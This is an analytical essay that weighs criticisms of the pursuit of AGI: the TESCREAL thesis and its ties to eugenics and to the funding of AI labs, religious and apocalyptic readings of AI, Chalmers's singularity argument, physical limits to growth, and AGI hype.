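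The charge of conspiracy theory is unfair, since Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published books, public institutions and known investments, and their account doesn't require a plot. The point about politics is stronger, because someone who wants a public health service to offer life-extending treatment is a transhumanist but may reject nearly all the other ideologies on the list.

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, concedes more to those who use the term. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and wants research to stop indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan points out that both men assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get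 very strange very soon, that AI will do much to determine it, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats also disagree about nearly everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections. A name for such shared assumptions is useful to outsiders, as “liberal democracy” would be to the peasant.

Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as a creed, as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies must accept the rest. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist, although the TESCREAL thesis implies that he is close to them.

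Torres has answered that the disagreement between effective altruists and effective accelerationists (the latter want AI developed as fast as possible) is shallow. DAIR quotes Torres as saying that the two visions of the future "are more or less identical". Torres (2023) also notes, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a time described him as a "TESCREAList". This appears to be a joke, since it came after "cyberpunk activist", but he evidently didn't mind being associated with the term.

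If the visions are identical, however, they can't explain why Yudkowsky wants to stop AGI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up. The difference most likely comes from what each believes about the danger. Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) is also hard to reconcile with the phrase "as quickly as possible" in Torres's summary, because Bostrom argued there that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Torres can reply that Bostrom still thought people should build an AGI once they could make it safe, and that his readers did not wait, as the history of the companies shows.

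### The founders and their money

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010. According to Globaia, Hassabis approached Thiel at Thiel's California mansion after that year's Singularity Summit and secured an investment. Musk and Tallinn were also early backers. Thiel was by then a patron of Yudkowsky's institute, to which he gave more than $1.6 million.

In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI. Two years later it received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and run by effective altruists. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives in 2021, raised $704 million within about a year. Of that, $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then the most famous effective altruist and has since been convicted of fraud. Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested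 early.

Globaia's list should not include the $5.16 million that the digest shows going from Open Philanthropy to xAI, Musk's AI company. According to the digest's own note, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a charity whose director, Hendrycks, advises xAI, so it was not an investment in xAI.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI has since said that its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, which would make Open Philanthropy's share roughly a fifth of the donations. The $30 million equals 3% of the original pledge to OpenAI, most of which never arrived, and 0.3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested in 2023.

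The most telling evidence is a February 2023 tweet in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning against AGI, but his claim about DeepMind fits the story of the Singularity Summit.

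So the third claim is largely right about how the companies began, but it is less clear that utopia was the attraction. Musk called AGI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and helped found OpenAI anyway. In May 2015 Altman emailed him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. This supports Gebru and Torres in one respect, because it shows that ideas about superintelligence led people to commit large amounts of money. But Altman's email relied on the idea that a dangerous technology was coming regardless, which a person could believe without any hope of becoming posthuman.

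Some of the money was an investment rather than a gift. The administrators of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange later sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion. The sale would have pleased an investor who had never heard of longtermism and cared only about returns.

### Eugenics and the intelligence test

The English scientist Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their natural abilities, and that a nation could produce a highly gifted race by judicious marriages over several generations. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the TESCREAL paper describes two methods his followers used. Positive eugenics meant increasing the frequency of desirable traits, for example by urging gifted people to have more children, while negative eugenics meant preventing people thought unfit from having any. California sterilised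 people by force from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the Californian programme as a template.

Eugenicists needed a way to decide who was unfit, and psychologists provided intelligence tests. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical one, which they designed to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. Binet warned against treating the score as a fixed quantity. The American psychologist Henry Goddard translated the test and used it to identify the "feeble-minded", whom he wanted to keep from having children. In 1916 Lewis Terman of Stanford University, also a eugenicist, published the version that made the IQ score famous.

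During the First World War, army psychologists tested about 1.7 million American recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to argue that immigrants from northern Europe were innately more intelligent than those from the south and east. But immigrants who had spent longer in America scored higher, which suggests that the tests partly measured familiarity with American life. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930. By then Congress had restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. The Supreme Court had also allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had classed as feeble-minded, although historians later found that her school reports were ordinary.

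Gebru and Torres call all this the first wave of eugenics, which declined in the 1970s. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation and advocates presented improvement as a personal choice instead of a state programme.

### What descends from what

Transhumanism does have a historical connection to eugenics. Huxley wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", partly by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity", and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia says he developed transhumanism during his presidency, but he wrote this two years before it began. The error makes little difference, because he had been promoting eugenics since the 1930s. In that decade, however, he also co-wrote a book attacking Nazi race science, so even in his case the word "eugenics" covers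 both his views and the Nazi views he opposed.

Of the other ideologies in the bundle, extropianism and singularitarianism grew out of transhumanism and so inherit its ancestry. Globaia's digest has a "lineage" entry for each of the seven, but several of these entries contain no lineage. The one on cosmism reports that Goertzel wanted to create "transhuman AGI". The one on longtermism quotes Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind", so long as it left the far future intact. The remark is chilling, but it has nothing to do with longtermism's ancestry. Effective altruism came mainly from utilitarian moral philosophy and campaigns against poverty. Gebru and Torres have found that these movements resemble eugenics and share members with transhumanism, but this does not show descent from either.

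Their most damaging material comes from the Extropians' mailing list, which Torres searched. In messages from 1996, leading figures ranked races by "intelligence", and members worried that the press would call them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". In one of the messages, Bostrom, then 23, wrote that black people were more stupid than white people, added that he believed this, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it.

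After hearing that somebody was going through the archive, Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023 and apologised for it. He called it disgusting, said that it did not represent his views then or now, and recalled that he had apologised to the list within a day of sending it. He added that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word. He wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was not his field, and that he would leave the question to others. Oxford University investigated, and according to Bostrom it concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

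An email Bostrom wrote as a student is poor evidence of what he believes in middle age. His apology is better evidence. In it he rejected the slur and the contempt but declined to reject the hypothesis behind them, and his critics were entitled to point that out. But this is weak evidence that AGI companies carry on a eugenic tradition, since most of their staff have presumably never read the Extropian list.

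Gebru and Torres also point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than more intelligent people. The phrase comes from the eugenicists. But Bostrom adds that IQ scores had been rising for a century, and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it. He does take deliberate enhancement seriously. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he estimates that choosing the most promising of ten embryos might add about 11 IQ points to the child. This fits Gebru and Torres's definition of second-wave eugenics, which doesn't stretch the word "eugenics" very far.

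Defenders of such choices reply that the great evil of eugenics was force, and that parents who pick an embryo have not sterilised anyone. Some bioethicists call their own position "liberal eugenics". The philosopher Robert Sparrow counters that if parents have a duty to produce the best child they can, and society decides what counts as best, then prejudice will push them towards the same traits that the old eugenicists favoured, even without a law. In a society that discriminates by skin colour, for example, parents would have a reason to select for pale skin.

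Sparrow's argument is about reproduction, however, and building an AGI does not change anyone's genes. To extend the argument to AGI, Gebru and Torres need something that both projects share. The best candidate is the idea that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it is always better. AI researchers took the phrase "general intelligence" from psychology. Contributors to Goertzel's 2007 book on AGI remarked that the subject was unpopular partly because of controversies "stoked by *The Bell Curve*", the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray that connected race with IQ.

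But an idea's ancestry does not show that it is false or harmful, and nearly every position has some bad or embarrassing ancestor. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists. Drug trials rely on statistics, but nobody thinks this makes them eugenic. The intelligence theory behind Hendrycks's ten-part definition of AGI bears the name of Raymond Cattell, another advocate of eugenics, but signing that definition did not make Marcus a eugenicist. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on an effective altruist forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric to theological disputes of the early and middle 20th century.

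Gebru and Torres can say that they use history to explain attitudes, not to refute arguments. That use is legitimate, and Torres presents the framework this way in the encyclopedia article, as an account of the "root causes" of the AGI race. But they then have to show that these attitudes were passed down to the present and affect what companies build.

### Whether the old attitudes persist and do harm

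A striking recent example is PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tried out around the end of the 2010s. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported in 2023 that it rated people partly by IQ, adding points only for scores above 120 and deducting them for an average score of 100. According to Globaia, people who worked on poverty or the climate got low values, and those who worked on AI got the highest. Many employers prefer intelligent staff, but very few have written down a formula that penalises average intelligence, which is in the spirit of 1920s eugenics. However, PELTIV was a trial by one organisation, which does not build AI.

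In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. The first version of the paper took its definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a 1994 *Wall Street Journal* editorial that it described as the work of a group of 52 psychologists. The editorial defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. It also defended much of what *The Bell Curve* had said about race, including the claim that the average IQ of black Americans was about 85, compared with 100 for white Americans. Its organiser had invited 131 researchers to sign, and 48 had explicitly refused. When critics pointed all this out, Bubeck and his colleagues dropped the definition.

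The borrowed sentence doesn't mention race, and the researchers could have found a similar one in a textbook. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than sympathy. Still, it is of some interest that they announced the first signs of general intelligence without looking into where their idea of it came from. The episode doesn't show that GPT-4 treated anybody worse as a result.

That missing step is the main weakness of the fifth claim. Gebru and Torres list real harms. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could filter them out. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a small company that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors lost interest because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although large models do badly in those languages. But clothing firms also pay people in poor countries as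 little as they can, and they do it to save money, not because of a theory about posthumans. Investors also follow fashions without any such theory. Gebru's own stochastic parrots paper had already traced prejudice in what the models write to the training text, an explanation that doesn't require the engineers to have any ideology.

Gebru and Torres do suggest one way ideology could make things worse. They say the movement uses "the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". A manager who believes AGI will cure all disease may find it easier to overlook a labelling contract in Nairobi. This is plausible, but so far it is conjecture, and oil and tobacco companies have evaded accountability for decades without claiming such ambitious goals.

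Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* (2025) traces the history of methods, such as sorting people into types by measuring them. Data & Society, a research institute that hosted Chan in conversation with Gebru and Torres, describes the book as drawing a direct line from the eugenicists' techniques of "datafication and prediction" to today's big data. People who have never heard of Galton can do the same damage with these methods, so this kind of argument doesn't depend on what anyone in Silicon Valley believes.

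Torres also worries about what people might do for the sake of utopia, and asks what would be ruled out if "the ends can justify the means, and the end is paradise". Brennan replies that philosophers often discuss horrible thought experiments without acting on them. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, which Brennan admits is the source of the danger, but mostly they give money away, split it between present and future causes, and advise people against taking harmful jobs. Bankman-Fried's fraud is an exception. Brennan says that the movement universally condemned it, and it did so once he was caught. Brennan's essay does not respond to the paper's most serious accusation, which is about eugenics.

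### Ideology, profit or curiosity

Many people who work on AGI hold none of the seven ideologies, and Gebru and Torres accept this. Their claim is about the people who choose the goals and fund the work. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, reports Torres's view that the ideas are dangerous because of their hold on the very rich. A survey showing that most engineers had never heard of cosmism would therefore not refute the thesis, which depends on the leaders' motives. But the leaders had other possible motives for pursuing AGI.

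Curiosity is the oldest of these motives. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities". Huxley's essay came two years later and the Extropy Institute 33 years later. Simon and Newell did not promise a chess champion as a step towards populating the galaxy. In 2015 Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, why he carried on with research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The philosopher Seth Lazar has this older history in mind when he calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address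 the other strands.

Profit is the other rival explanation, and public statements can't rule it out. When Altman says that "we will have unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out", he may sincerely believe it, but he would have good reason to say the same thing if he only wanted investors. Decisions in which belief and profit favor different choices would be better evidence.

DeepMind and OpenAI both worked on AGI for years when it earned them very little, which is evidence against profit as their original motive, though not against curiosity. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This is an imperfect test of ideological influence because the board accused him of a lack of candour, not of any ideological offence. But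 if the TESCREAL ideologies had controlled OpenAI, the board members closest to them should have fared better.

Comparisons between companies would help too. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of China's Alibaba, called AGI the company's primary objective, and no one has traced Alibaba's funding to a Singularity Summit. If companies with no connection to these movements pursue the same goal in the same way, the movements are not needed to explain the pursuit, at least now. Torres could reply that Alibaba copied the goal from American laboratories that did get it from the bundle. That may well be true, but a company that copies a rival's goal for fear of falling behind is responding to competition. Private papers would be more useful still if they showed executives turning down money for the sake of a posthuman future, or citing that future to justify an expensive decision to colleagues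 who didn't need a sales pitch. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is a small piece of private evidence, and it mentions Google rather than a posthuman future.

These movements probably mattered a great deal when AGI was an eccentric ambition with few backers, and matter much less now that some of the largest companies in the world support it. Even if Altman gave up every one of these ideologies, Microsoft would still want a return on its ten billion dollars. This weakens Torres's suggestion that understanding the ideologies is crucial to combating the race to build AGI.

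## The argument that AGI is a religious or transhumanist fantasy

Gebru and Torres connect AGI to transhumanism through people and money. Other critics call the future that believers in AGI expect a fantasy. Some of them mean that the belief has the form of a religion, with a coming transformation, a chosen few who will be saved, everlasting life and an all-knowing being. Others mean that physics or biology rules out the promised future. People often confuse these arguments, partly because Kurzweil is the favourite target of both, but whether a belief resembles a religion doesn't determine whether the future it predicts is physically possible.

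### A thousand years of machines and salvation

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology has been a religious project for about a thousand years. He meant this literally, claiming that technology "has been and remains suffused with religious belief".

*Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, Scialabba's review of Noble's book, summarizes the history Noble tells. In the early Middle Ages, Christian writers began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost, and Benedictine monks filled their monasteries with watermills, clocks and metal forges. Noble finds the same hope in Roger Bacon, Francis Bacon, Newton and the Freemasons, and ends with atomic weapons, space travel, AI and genetic engineering.

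Noble's evidence about AI consists largely of statements by AI researchers, several of which appear in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a civilisation that might turn the whole universe into "an extended thinking entity". Edward Fredkin taught courses at MIT and Stanford on "saving the world" and hoped for a "global algorithm" that would bring peace. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, thought a mind might survive death if a machine supported it. Noble commented, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?"

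Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, was not persuaded by Noble's argument. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, he points out that the horse collar and better glass-making came before the 12th-century prophet Joachim of Fiore, one of Noble's early examples of a religious motive for invention. Barnes thinks that people wanted the technology anyway and justified it in whatever terms their culture respected, which in medieval Europe were Christian. He also complains that Noble never shows what proportion of modern scientists and engineers held such beliefs. This is a serious problem for the chapter on AI, because quotations from a few men can show that some people in the field had religious hopes for it, but not that the field depended on those hopes.

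### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower claim and supported it better. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, examined popular science books, mainly two by Moravec (*Mind Children* and *Robot*) and two by Kurzweil (*The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*). He compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation, which share three elements that he had set out in an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI* (2008):

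- *Alienation.* In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a world full of evil. In Moravec and Kurzweil, minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die.
- *A new world.* God's kingdom replaces the present one. In the modern version, machines and human minds live in cyberspace, and intelligence spreads across the universe.
- *New bodies.* The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into machines, and even to bring back the dead by simulating them.

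In both cases the change is also inevitable, because of God's plan in one and evolution and accelerating technology in the other. Kurzweil is fairly open about the resemblance, calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion.

Geraci also tried to measure how far these ideas had spread. In his survey of robot hobbyists, 30% had read at least one of the books. A committee of the US Congress discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found on a NASA campus in California.

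Some of his findings point the other way. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, thought it was a long way off or impossible. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked for years, many people told Geraci they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Geraci accepts that robotics research mostly does not depend on these promises. His evidence shows, as he intended, that the ideas were well known, but not that they motivated the research.

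Geraci also describes Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. Japanese engineers and workers could include robots in their religion without expecting them to end history. He concludes that a society's religion affects how it receives a technology, whether or not prophecies about it come true.

### The great white robot god

David Golumbia, a critic of the politics of computing, added race to the argument in his essay "The Great White Robot God: Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy". The podcaster J. G. Michael, who interviewed him about it, reports that the essay grew out of Golumbia's interest in the New Atheists, especially Sam Harris, who had joined disputes about race and IQ. Golumbia thought that parts of the technology industry and the far right shared an almost religious reverence for rationality and a contempt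 for emotion. He considered Kurzweil's Singularity crankery. He also argued that Yudkowsky's thinking "dovetails with the alt right", although Yudkowsky has firmly distanced himself from the movement.

Golumbia's evidence, at least as Michael reports it, is that different groups share the same attitudes. This has the same weakness as Gebru and Torres's argument about eugenics, because people can admire logic for different reasons. Syed Mustafa Ali makes a related case in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, criticising Geraci for neglecting race and colonialism. Even if Golumbia and Ali are right about the politics, they have explained who finds AGI attractive, and engineers could still build it.

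### Machine gods in 2026

Gebru has taken up the religious comparison in blunter terms. In November 2026, in Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she said that she keeps having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she answers that she is not the person they should be asking. She also described what she takes to be the coded message of AI's wealthy backers, which is that there will be a utopia if they control the machine god and an apocalypse if they don't. (Whether they say this to make money is a separate question.)

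Gebru is right that people who predict a godlike machine have to supply the evidence. But OpenAI's charter describes a system that does most paid work better than people, and a system could do that without being godlike. Gebru argues against the godlike machine, which is easier to dispute than the system in the charter.

AI's promoters have invited the comparison with religion. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) describe the hope for AGI as hope for a "robot god" that will rescue people from themselves. They recall that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. In 2014 Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2023 Altman called OpenAI's product "magic intelligence in the sky". According to the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina*, the engineer Anthony Levandowski filed papers in 2015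 for a nonprofit called Way of the Future, whose declared purpose was to bring about and worship a godhead based on AI.

Some of these examples are less religious than they look. Hanna and Bender also quote the investor Masayoshi Son, who said at the White House in January 2025 that AGI would come very soon and that this was "the beginning of our golden age". Donald Trump had announced a golden age in his inaugural address the day before, so Son was probably flattering him. Musk's demon was a metaphor for danger, and the office chant may have had no religious meaning. Levandowski is the clearest case of literal religion, but he was known for self-driving cars and did not run a company that was building AGI.

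### Whether the likeness counts against the belief

A belief can resemble religion and still be true. When Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the Book of Genesis. That resemblance stopped mattering in 1965, when astronomers reported the faint radiation left over from the universe's hot early state. In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) compares superintelligent AI with an all-knowing deity, but he assumes that people can build it and worries that they would obey it without thinking.

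Critics can instead point to the track record of such predictions. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, writes that no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true, and asks why Moravec's and Kurzweil's should be different. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but he concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike earlier prophets, cite trends in computing that anyone can measure. Geraci doubts that the trends will continue, and thinks the leap from modest products to godlike machines is much larger than its proponents admit. His example of a modest product was Google's software for suggesting short replies to emails, which Kurzweil was working on in 2018. Chatbots were writing whole essays within five years, so Geraci underestimated how quickly the products would improve, although nobody has yet uploaded a mind.

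Another ground for suspicion is wishful thinking, since people who badly want to escape death might persuade themselves that the Singularity will come in time to save them. If so, their predicted dates should tend to fall near the end of their own expected lives. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and did not find the pattern. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, which is a reason to doubt the forecasts but little evidence that fear of death shaped them.

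### Chalmers's argument for a singularity

Somebody can also argue for a singularity without any appeal to prophecy. Chalmers did so in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
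2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The timing is loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence blindly, and that people may one day be able to simulate a brain. For the second, he argues that engineers will probably create AI by a method they can improve, so better versions will follow. The third relies on the idea that a more intelligent system is better at designing intelligent systems.

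That last idea needs an assumption about returns. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. After 25 generations, intelligence has grown almost elevenfold. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. Chalmers knows that diminishing returns could block the argument, and he does not claim to have proved that they won't. (The example also assumes that intelligence has a scale on which "10% more" means something. He replies that any ability will do, provided that it helps a system to design successors with more of it.)

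Critics can reject any of the premises, as Landgrebe and Smith reject the first, but they have to give reasons, and a resemblance to the Rapture is not one. Chalmers also discusses how future people might reconstruct the dead from their writings, and remarks that his own strategy is to write about the singularity, in case his successors want to bring him back to prove him wrong. He may have been half serious, but the remark has no bearing on his premises.

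### What physics and biology rule out

The third premise depends on growth continuing for a while, and the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker thinks people in Silicon Valley forget that growth stops. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he makes both arguments about fantasy. Making New Worlds' *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)* quotes him as calling belief in the Singularity "a religion predicated on growth". But most of his distinctive points are about what is physically possible. According to Cognitive Resonance's *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, he treats uploading, the Singularity, space settlement and AGI as parts of one vision of salvation by technology.

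*Mind uploading* means recording a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, which took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, and the map showed how the cells were arranged but not how they behaved. Even a perfect copy might not allow the original person to survive. Moravec and Kurzweil think that a person is a pattern, so anyone with the same pattern is the same person. But if the scan left the original alive, there would be two people, and the original would still die. Chalmers thinks the most promising way round this would be to replace the brain bit by bit while its owner stays conscious.

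Settling Mars has more immediate problems. Biblioracle's *We're Not Going to Colonize Mars* summarises Becker's list. Saliva would boil in the mouth of anyone without a space suit. The soil is poisonous, and radiation would force settlers to live mostly underground. Gravity is about a third of Earth's, so pregnant women might have to live in a centrifuge. The last point is partly a guess, since no woman has been pregnant in Martian gravity, but the others are enough to make a city there a terrible place to live. The Space Review quotes Becker as saying that "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". These are problems for human bodies, however. Robots have worked on Mars for years, and Moravec expected machines, not people, to spread through space.

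### Thirteen doublings

Becker's most general point is that exponential growth always ends. Do the Math, a blog by the physicist Tom Murphy, shows how soon growth in energy use would end. Murphy starts with humanity's energy use when he wrote, roughly 12 terawatts (trillion watts), and assumes it grows 2.3% a year, a little below the American average since 1650. At that rate, use doubles about every 30 years and grows tenfold in a century.

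The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 10,000 times Murphy's starting figure of 12 terawatts. Energy use could double only about 13 times before reaching that limit (log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3), which would take 400 years. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* gives a more recent starting figure of 20 terawatts, so most of the first doubling has already happened. After about 45 doublings from Murphy's starting point, or 1,350 years, people would need the entire output of the sun.

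Fusion power would not help, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so extra heat P, added to absorbed sunlight S, changes the temperature roughly as

T_new = T × (1 + P/S)^(1/4).

If the average temperature starts at 288 kelvin (15°C) and P equals S, it rises to about 342 kelvin (69°C). Three doublings earlier, when P was an eighth of S, waste heat alone would already make the Earth almost 9°C warmer. So the practical limit is closer to ten doublings than thirteen.

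Murphy calls his assumptions "deeply flawed", because energy use will probably grow more slowly once the population stops growing. He wants to show that growth at this rate must stop, not to predict when it will.

The calculation shows that growth cannot continue forever, but AGI needs growth only until somebody builds one. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion brains use 0.16 terawatts, less than 1% of the energy humanity uses now. General intelligence is therefore far from a physical limit. Today's chips are much less efficient than brains, and a company that relied on brute force could run out of power quickly. A one-gigawatt data centre that doubled its consumption every year would need as much energy as all of humanity uses now in a little over 14 years. The company's engineers would have to find better methods well before then.

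In a passage quoted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends level off, but he thinks computing needs so little matter and energy that its exponential growth won't end for a long time. He may be right about computing, but his argument doesn't support promises of endless growth in everything else.

### AGI without the rest

A company could build software that meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter without uploading anyone's mind, sending anyone to Mars or ending ageing and death. Becker also dismisses AGI in Duran's *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, but his point that saliva would boil on Mars is not evidence about software, so he needs a separate argument against AGI.

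His objections matter more when people use the promised future to justify what they do now. Hanna and Bender report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said not to worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. That would be a good reason only if AGI arrived soon and found a remedy that scientists have missed, and governments then paid for it. Governments have been slow to pay for the remedies they already have.

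## How AGI hype works

In his argument about the climate, Schmidt asks the public to accept emissions now in return for a remedy that nobody can inspect yet. Critics call this hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or policy support. Hype need not be dishonest, since someone who believes an inflated claim can spread it just as well as someone who is lying.

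In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna make the harsher accusation of a con, which they define as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets" (quoted in Horgan, *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, 2026). That requires a seller who hopes to profit and a product that does not do what the seller promised. Every AI company hopes to profit, but critics have to show product by product that the promises were not met.

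### One name for many products

Bender thinks the selling began with the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and three colleagues coined in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop. In her account, they needed a phrase that would tie together unrelated problems, appeal to a funder and distance them from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces, and to programs that supposedly recognise criminals by their faces. Bender argues that the shared label lets salespeople borrow one program's credibility to sell another. A police chief impressed by a chatbot may put more trust in the criminal-spotting program, although the two have little else in common.

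This is a good reason to ask what a product does before buying it. But Bender also writes that these are all separate systems, each built for its purpose, which is now only partly true. One chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form. It can't replace the specialised software for proteins, but its range is real and not just an impression created by the word "AI".

### From a claim to money

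Claims about AGI typically start with someone who has something to sell. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Journalists report such statements because a chief executive's forecast is news whether or not it is right. Horgan adds that *The Washington Post*, *The Guardian*, the Associated Press and others have formed partnerships with AI companies, and asks whether they can still report on AI critically. The question is fair, but he doesn't give an example of a story that one of them softened.

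Investors who hear the claim often enough begin to fear missing out. Bender cites estimates that worldwide investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, and that AI companies received 64% of the money invested in American start-ups in the first half of 2025. The spending then makes the next round of claims more believable, because outsiders assume that people who risk so much money must have good information. Governments also lend their support, as when Donald Trump endorsed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on data centres.

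In the past, funders eventually lost patience. The American government cut its support after a critical report on machine translation in 1966, and the British government did the same after another critical report in 1973. Researchers call the periods after such cuts "AI winters". Many researchers kept working on translation, speech or planning but stopped calling it AI. In the 1980s the United States spent about $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear of Japan. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, thinks the initiative failed even by its own standards.

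These failures discredited the promises, but some of the technology later worked. The enthusiasts of the early 1960s were right that machine translation was possible, although they badly underestimated how long it would take. Millions of people now use it every day.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the promise of AGI "deep hype". It is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which in his view makes it almost impossible to check now. Someone who promises a better insulin, by contrast, has to produce it within a few years or disappoint everybody. Belsunces Gonçalves lists four uncertainties about AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. He lists five more about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

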